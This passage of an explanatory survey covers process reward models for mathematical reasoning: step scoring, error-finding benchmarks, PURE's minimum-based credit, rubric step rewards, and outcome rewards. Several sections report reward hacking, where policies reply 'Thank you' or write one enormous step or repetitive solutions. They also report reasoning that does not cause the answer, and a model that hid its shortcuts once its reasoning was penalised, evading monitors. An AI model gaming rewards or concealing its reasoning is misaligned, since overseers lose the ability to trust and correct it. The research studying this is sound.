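Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of PRM, policy and dataset. Averaged over both PRMs, it rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. Editing the selected features lowered the scores of wrong steps by about 0.04 on average and hardly changed the scores of the other steps. As a control, Song and colleagues made the same kind of edit to randomly chosen features, which had almost no effect on either group. This shows that particular features influence the score, and the study of thinking models lacks that kind of evidence.

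The comparison doesn't show that the features represent style. The comparison group included right steps as well as low-scoring wrong steps, so a selected feature might track the topic, the difficulty or even a real sign of sound reasoning that the high-scoring wrong steps happened to share. The statistical threshold was also easy to pass, since with 1,000 labelled steps and a far larger comparison group, a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations would be enough. Comparing high-scoring wrong steps with right steps that scored equally highly would isolate the problem better.

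The reduction of 0.04 is also too small to help find errors at a fixed cut-off, since a wrong step scored at 0.97 would still pass easily at 0.93. It can help in beam search, where a small change can reverse the order of two close candidates. Applying the method to the 40 formatting features would show whether they contribute to the losses of thinking models.

### Training a PRM on thinking traces

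An alternative is to train the PRM on the kind of text it will judge. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonFlux-PRM*, first measured how existing PRMs handle such text. A thinking model's output has two parts, a long thinking trace and a tidy final response that presents the solution step by step. They used each PRM to select the 1,000 outputs with the highest mean step score from 59,000 by a Gemini model, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each selection. If a PRM can recognise good reasoning, fine-tuning on its selection should produce a better model.

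| How the researchers chose the 1,000 examples | AIME 2024 and 2025 (of 60) | MATH500 (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 11 | 68.4 | 34.8 |
| Math-Shepherd | 6 | 67.8 | 33.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 8 | 71.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 14 | 73.2 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 18 | 77.0 | 39.4 |
| The same 72B PRM, scoring only final responses | 19 | 77.8 | 40.9 |
| Selection by people (the s1k dataset) | 20 | 78.8 | 41.4 |

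Zou and colleagues emphasise that every PRM did worse than human selection when it scored the traces. But the two Qwen PRMs did well compared with random selection. The larger one added 8.6 points on MATH500, so its scores for thinking traces carry useful information. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Qwen's PRMs respond almost only to formatting in such text, although formatting might be related to quality.

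The researchers attribute the remaining gap to the difference between thinking traces and final responses, but the evidence is slight. Scoring only the final responses improved the larger PRM's results by one AIME problem, four MATH500 problems and three GPQA questions.

Their own model, ReasonFlux-PRM, learned from 10,000 traces with final responses in mathematics and science. Three measures make up the training reward for each step of the trace:

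- **Alignment:** how similar the step's text is to the corresponding step of the final response, as measured by a model that turns text into vectors.
- **Quality:** a rating of the step's logic by a strong language model such as GPT-4o.
- **Coherence:** how similar the step is to the one before it, compared with steps from unrelated traces.

A separate reward applies to the whole trace. The 7-billion-parameter ReasonFlux-PRM selected better fine-tuning data than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B or human curators did. Zou and colleagues report average gains of 12.1% from fine-tuning on its selections, 4.5% from using it as a reward in reinforcement learning and 6.3% from using it in best-of-N selection.

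These results suggest that a PRM designed for thinking traces is more useful with them. They don't show whether the PRM can find mistakes in a trace, and the reward gives some reason to doubt that it can. The false line 5x = 6x − 7 differs only in its last number from the line 5x = 6x − 14 in a correct final response, so its alignment with that response would probably be high. The check that exposes the mistake has no counterpart in the final response, so its alignment could be low.

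The reward makes this worse by weighting each of the three measures by the exponential of its own value, so the highest counts most. A step with 0.9 for alignment, 0.2 for quality and 0.5 for coherence would get 0.62, compared with 0.53 for a plain average. Under the weakest-link principle, the 0.2 for quality, which rates the step's logic, would decide the score instead.

### Locating errors in long traces

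DeltaBench tests error-finding directly, using 1,236 traces by three early thinking models. The traces cover mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning, and average 4,418 tokens. To avoid tiny steps, He and colleagues had GPT-4 group passages separated by blank lines into sections that each deal with one subtask, about 16 per trace. Annotators with master's or doctoral degrees then marked each section for errors, for usefulness and for whether any reflection in it was correct.

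Under this labelling, the section with the wrong guess in the fraction example would count as an error and the section with the correction wouldn't, since the evaluator has to find every faulty section, not only the first. The score is the F1 for faulty sections, calculated for each trace and then averaged.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 29.2 overall, with 29.6 on mathematics and 23.8 on programming. It found 30% of the faulty sections, and 35% of the sections it flagged were faulty. The overall score can't be compared with the model's 73.5 on ProcessBench, because finding every error is a different task from finding the first. The cut-off also put the model at a disadvantage. He and colleagues treated a section as flagged if its score was more than one standard deviation below the dataset average. If the scores followed a bell curve, that rule would flag 16% of sections, however many were faulty.

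General language models that wrote a critique did slightly better, and the best of them, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 40.8. Thinking models had no advantage as critics, and OpenAI's o1-preview scored below the small GPT-4o-mini. On ProcessBench, by contrast, o1-mini was far ahead of the other models in the original tests. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own traces than on those of other thinking models, which suggests that a model tends to miss the kinds of mistake it makes.

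These results offer little support for the idea that reasoning before the verdict solves the problem of long traces, but they don't refute it. The critics weren't trained as judges, and all date from early 2025 or before, so current models would probably score much higher. The critics also had to report every error in a trace at once, whereas a judge such as StepWiser examines one chunk at a time. A fairer test would run trained step judges and step scorers from the same base model on DeltaBench's sections.

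A judge can also assess how well a reflection finds and fixes problems, instead of whether it contains an error. *R2-Write* (2026) does this for open-ended writing. Its reward depends on whether the problem the model identified in its draft is real, whether the proposed revision suits the task's criteria, and whether the final text makes that revision. With Qwen3-8B, adding this reward to reinforcement learning shortened the thinking traces by 20% and kept the gains in writing quality. The reflections also scored much better, but this was expected because they were scored on the same three criteria that the reward used.

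In mathematics, the same criteria would give credit to step 3 of the fraction trace, which gets none under the graph method. The step identifies a real problem, since 7 doesn't satisfy the equation, and the final answer reflects the correction. A reflection that raises a false doubt would get no credit. The criteria don't specify how to score reflections that confirm an answer, since these identify no problem, yet they were the largest group that Kang and colleagues found.

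## Training a model against step scores

Best-of-N selection only chooses among solutions the policy would have written anyway. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to write high-scoring solutions more often, including any that score well only because they are unlike the PRM's training data.

The standard form of reinforcement learning for language models penalises the policy for moving far from its starting point. Under that penalty, the best policy gives a solution y the probability

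π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀ is the starting policy, r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting policy's solutions is of an odd kind that is wrong but scores 0.99, while all the others score 0.50. A user who samples 16 solutions has a 1.6% chance of getting even one of the odd kind. With β = 0.05, training multiplies the odds of the odd kind by e^9.8, or about 18,000, and the best policy writes it 95% of the time. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but it moves in that direction. Overcrediting, the habit of accepting wrong steps that PRISM aims to reduce, therefore does more harm in training than in selection.

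The policy also tends to learn the easiest way to earn reward first. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a policy that earns reward for correct answers and for using the required format. If the problems are too hard, the format reward climbs to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero. A PRM's score can rise in a similar way if convincing steps are easier to learn than correct ones. Tiwari and colleagues found that PRM reward can approach its maximum while accuracy remains very low.

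### Why adding up step scores fails

Reinforcement learning usually values an action by the sum of the rewards that follow it. If nine steps of a ten-step solution score 0.9 and one wrong step scores 0.1, the total is 8.2. A correct five-step solution that scores 0.9 on every step totals 4.5, so the sum favours the wrong solution. Using the lowest step score instead reverses the order, because the wrong solution gets 0.1 and the correct one gets 0.9.

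The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests summing the logarithms of the scores, which also puts these two solutions in the right order, at −3.25 and −0.53. But this sum is the logarithm of the product, which falls with every extra step, so the policy would learn to write fewer steps.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trace most reward hacking with PRMs to the sum. Their method, PURE, gives each step up to and including the worst one a return equal to the worst score, and gives later steps a return of zero. To get this effect without rewriting the training code, they reweight the scores before adding them up:

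rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T).

With T = 0.1, the value used in training, the reweighted scores add up to 0.10 for the flawed ten-step solution and 0.90 for the correct one.

An example from their training data shows how summing the rewards misleads a policy. A solution to a problem about rotating a complex number had three steps of planning, then six steps of working that went wrong partway. Their PRM gave most of the faulty steps negative scores. With summed rewards, the planning steps had returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six working steps had negative returns. Training on these returns would make planning more likely and working less likely, until the policy only planned. With the reweighted scores, all nine returns were slightly negative, and the first wrong step had the lowest.

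### PURE's training results

Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 problems from the MATH dataset. With summed rewards, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the policy's average score was about 30, down from 39.5 at the start. PURE remained stable for more than 200 steps. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

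| Starting model | Before training | Final answers only | PRM only | PRM, plus answers for 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |

Training on the PRM's scores alone worked about as well as training on final answers alone, and it reached the same accuracy on MATH problems with about 30% as many training steps. This setting favours the PRM. PRM800K covers nearly all MATH problems, so the PRM had probably been trained on human labels for most of them, although the policy's solutions changed during training.

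The best result, 53.3, depends heavily on one small benchmark. The model trained with the combined reward solved 82.5% of the AMC 2023 problems, against 60.0% for the one trained with the PRM alone, a difference of nine problems if the set has 40. On the other four benchmarks, the two averaged 46.0% and 45.4%. The other models' gains of 2 and 3 points are spread more evenly across the benchmarks, so a small number of known answers probably does help.

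### What the minimum does not cure

The table gives each run's best checkpoint, so it leaves out what happened later. When the PRM was the only reward, reward hacking appeared at around step 270 even with the minimum. The PRM's reward rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The policy had learned to reply with irrelevant remarks such as "Thank you", or with nothing at all. Such a reply contains no wrong step, and a step scorer uses only the text up to the step it is scoring, so the remark's score can't depend on whether a solution follows. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the PRM alone and concluded that the minimum only delays hacking.

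The way training compares solutions can create other loopholes. One version subtracted the average step reward of the other solutions from the reward for each step. This penalised solutions with more steps, so the policy learned to write each solution as one enormous step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps separately.

Rewarding answers that match known ones doesn't prevent every failure either. In a run that combined both rewards but doubled the weight of the PRM reward, the policy began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The answer checker accepted them, and the PRM's training data had no examples of such repetition. Training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried giving these solutions no reward for their answers, but the policy began to produce forms of repetition that their detector missed.

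The minimum also works poorly for thinking models. In the trace where the model guesses 7, checks it and corrects it to 14, the wrong guess has the lowest score. The steps that correct it come afterwards, so their return is zero. This training therefore favours avoiding writing down doubtful ideas over learning to correct them.

### DeepSeek's objections and later results

DeepSeek-R1, a thinking model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, made training on final answers alone the usual starting point for this kind of research. Its paper listed PRMs among the team's unsuccessful attempts and gave three reasons: steps are hard to define in general reasoning, the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge, and a learned PRM leads to reward hacking, so it has to be retrained, which takes extra resources. The team still thought PRMs were useful for ranking solutions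 and guiding search.

Later work has weakened the first two objections more than the third. Xiong and colleagues taught a policy to mark its own steps, and step labels from strong models have improved, but PURE's results support the warning about reward hacking. DeepSeek itself returned to learned evaluators in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. The team rewarded the proof-writing model with a verifier's score for the whole proof and kept retraining the verifier on new proofs.

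Step rewards have also worked outside mathematics. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) trained a data-analysis system with process rewards. It scored 78.7% on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench, beating a version trained with outcome rewards only. With outcome rewards alone, the policy's outputs lost variety after 200 updates and its reward stopped rising, whereas with process rewards the outputs stayed more varied and the reward kept rising.

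### Updating or gating the evaluator

One response to reward hacking is to retrain the PRM as the policy changes, so that new kinds of solution enter its training data. Cui and colleagues do this with their implicit PRM, which needs only final answers to update. In the PURE comparison, their policy averaged 48.9%, close to the 49.3% of the policy trained with PURE's fixed PRM alone. The two projects used different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of updating the PRM.

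The labels also limit what retraining can correct. If they come from final answers, retraining will lower the score of a trick that leads to wrong answers, but it won't reliably lower the score of bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

Another response is to count the process score only when the answer is right. *HaPRL* (2026) does this for a system that searches for visual information, with the reward

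R = r_outcome × r_process.

The reward equals the process score when the answer is right and is zero otherwise. A right answer with a process score of 0.5 therefore earns 0.5, while a wrong answer with a process score of 0.9 earns nothing. An empty reply would also earn nothing. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), Posterior-GRPO uses a similar rule for writing programs.

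With the gate, the policy learns nothing from a hard problem when every solution in the group is wrong, because all the rewards are zero. Credit for good intermediate steps could help most in these cases. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty with outcome rewards alone, on problems where the policy had to derive an answer or report that the premises were insufficient. Adding a correct derivation to every group stabilised training, but this requires a source of correct derivations.

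### Rewards from a step-wise rubric

The rubric study by Xie and colleagues keeps the outcome reward and adds a separate reward for each step. They first measured how often an outcome reward gives a step the wrong signal. A language model judged the steps in 1,000 solutions. In solutions with right answers, 18.2% of the steps were wrong but would be rewarded, and in solutions with wrong answers, about half the steps were correct but would be penalised.

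The criteria come from GPT-5, which solved each of 16,000 problems several times and compared its correct and flawed solutions. Each criterion describes a step the solution should contain, a common mistake, or an optional extra such as a cross-check. During training, the judge, gpt-oss-20b, matches these criteria to steps. The method compares each step's resulting reward with the rewards for the same step number in other solutions to the problem, then adds the result to the ordinary advantage for the final answer.

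Suppose four attempts at the fraction problem agree until step 4, when three expand the bracket correctly and one makes the slip. The correct expansions meet a rubric criterion, and the slip matches a mistake listed in the rubric. If only the flawed attempt gets the wrong answer, its outcome advantage is −1.73 at every step (ignoring a small reward for format). Steps 1 to 3 are equally good in all four attempts, so the rubric adds nothing there. At step 4 it adds another −1.73, for a total of −3.46. The method therefore penalises the mistake more than the correct steps before it, but it still penalises those steps.

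The next table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

| Reward | 8B policy | 32B policy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.4 | 54.6 |
| Final answer only (DAPO, a variant of GRPO) | 67.3 | 72.3 |
| Rubric, one score per solution | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Rubric, separate step scores | 72.5 | 75.8 |

Training against step scores beat training against a single rubric score by 3.6 and 2.8 points. The judge doesn't have to be very strong, since the 8-billion-parameter policy still averaged 71.0% with a 4-billion-parameter judge. The default judge agreed with human annotators 89.3% of the time on whether a criterion applied, and 80.7% of the time on which step it concerned.

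Xie and colleagues also argue that their method removes the incentive for a policy to loop through endless self-corrections. On 960 attempts at 2025 AIME problems, looping fell from 48.1% with a single rubric score to 26.5% with step scores. But the policy trained with step scores still learned to write many more self-correction phrases, averaging 14.8, compared with 0.9 before training and 25.4 with the single score. Their looping analysis doesn't include a policy trained only on final answers, so it doesn't show how much of this behaviour comes from the rubric.

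They say that keeping the two parts of the reward separate stops a policy from inflating its advantage by gaming the rubric. The formula doesn't support this, because the rubric's part is added to the advantage, so a step that the judge rates higher still gets a larger advantage. Merging the parts lowered accuracy by only half a point. Comparing each step with its counterparts in other solutions mattered far more. Without that comparison, accuracy fell to 56.8% and the policy collapsed to writing a single step, much like the collapse in PURE's experiments.

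The policy's reasoning may also have become more accurate. After training with step scores, 14 solutions in a set of 30 had right answers, and a language model rated every step in all 14 as correct. After training with the single score, this was true of 10 of the 12 solutions with right answers. These numbers are too small to show much by themselves.

### What outcome rewards leave unchecked

If step rewards invite hacking, a developer might prefer to reward only the final answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects a model's reasoning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on each of 40 tasks, including puzzles, geometry and matrix operations, and measured two properties of its reasoning before and after training.

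Causal importance measures how much the answer depends on the written reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each token and recorded how likely the model was to give its eventual answer. They compared each probability with the one for the full reasoning, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities, and averaged the results. If the full reasoning gives the answer a probability of 0.95, the divergence is about 0.001 for a truncated version that gives it 0.93 and 0.43 for one that gives it 0.10. A low average means the model had settled on its answer before it wrote the reasoning.

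Sufficiency measures whether a reader could work out the answer from the reasoning. The researchers deleted any explicit statement of the answer, then asked GPT-4o-mini for the answer twice, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if both replies agree.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On tasks where both ended up very low, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well as one trained to reason first. The reasoning had become unnecessary for those tasks, so the declines did little harm to accuracy. It would still mislead anyone who read it to learn how the model reached its answer.

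Yu and colleagues found two remedies. On eight tasks with very low scores, they first fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini. With 64 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. The other remedy was to add either measure to the outcome reward, which raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. A policy could raise sufficiency by copying the question into its reasoning, so they also removed paraphrases of the question and repeated the measurement. The gains remained.

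These results show that outcome rewards don't ensure checkable reasoning, but they don't show that a PRM would. Neither measure tests whether the steps are correct. A PRM doesn't test whether the policy uses the steps to reach its answer, so a policy could score highly by writing a correct derivation of an answer it had already chosen. The experiments also used small models with no earlier training as thinking models, so the proportions may differ for current systems.

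### Pressure on what the policy writes

Written reasoning helps people oversee a model because it can reveal behaviour that the final output hides. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers detected a reasoning model's cheating on programming tasks far more effectively when another model read its reasoning than when they monitored only its actions and outputs. GPT-4o could do this monitoring even though it was weaker than the model it monitored.

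Rewarding or penalising the reasoning can destroy this advantage. A policy that loses reward for writing that it will take a shortcut can avoid the penalty by not taking the shortcut or by not mentioning it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports a case at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share taken without mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A PRM that gives a low score to a step describing a shortcut would create the same incentive, although the penalty in this case did not come from a PRM.

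*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a forum post by a different Cheng from the one behind PURE, quotes further details from Google's safety report. The 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared, whereas signs of reward hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 89 of them mentioned, there were 126 at the end, 80 of them mentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts would have grown from 11 to 46. So the policy took more shortcuts overall, while a monitor that searched for the usual terms would have indicated fewer.

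The evidence comes from one small training run that was not part of any production model. In a similar run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which makes the evidence more convincing. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A developer can put less pressure on the policy by using the PRM to select training solutions only once, as Xiong and colleagues did with StepWiser. This still favours solutions the PRM scores highly, but the policy can't keep adapting to its scores over hundreds of updates.

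Any step evaluator also depends on the policy doing its reasoning in writing. Some models can control what that writing shows. In the forum post that quotes Google's safety report, Cheng writes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than any current model. Other designs may do part of the reasoning outside the text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequence of written thoughts. If a model does most of its reasoning before it writes anything, a PRM can give every written step a high score while checking very little of that reasoning.
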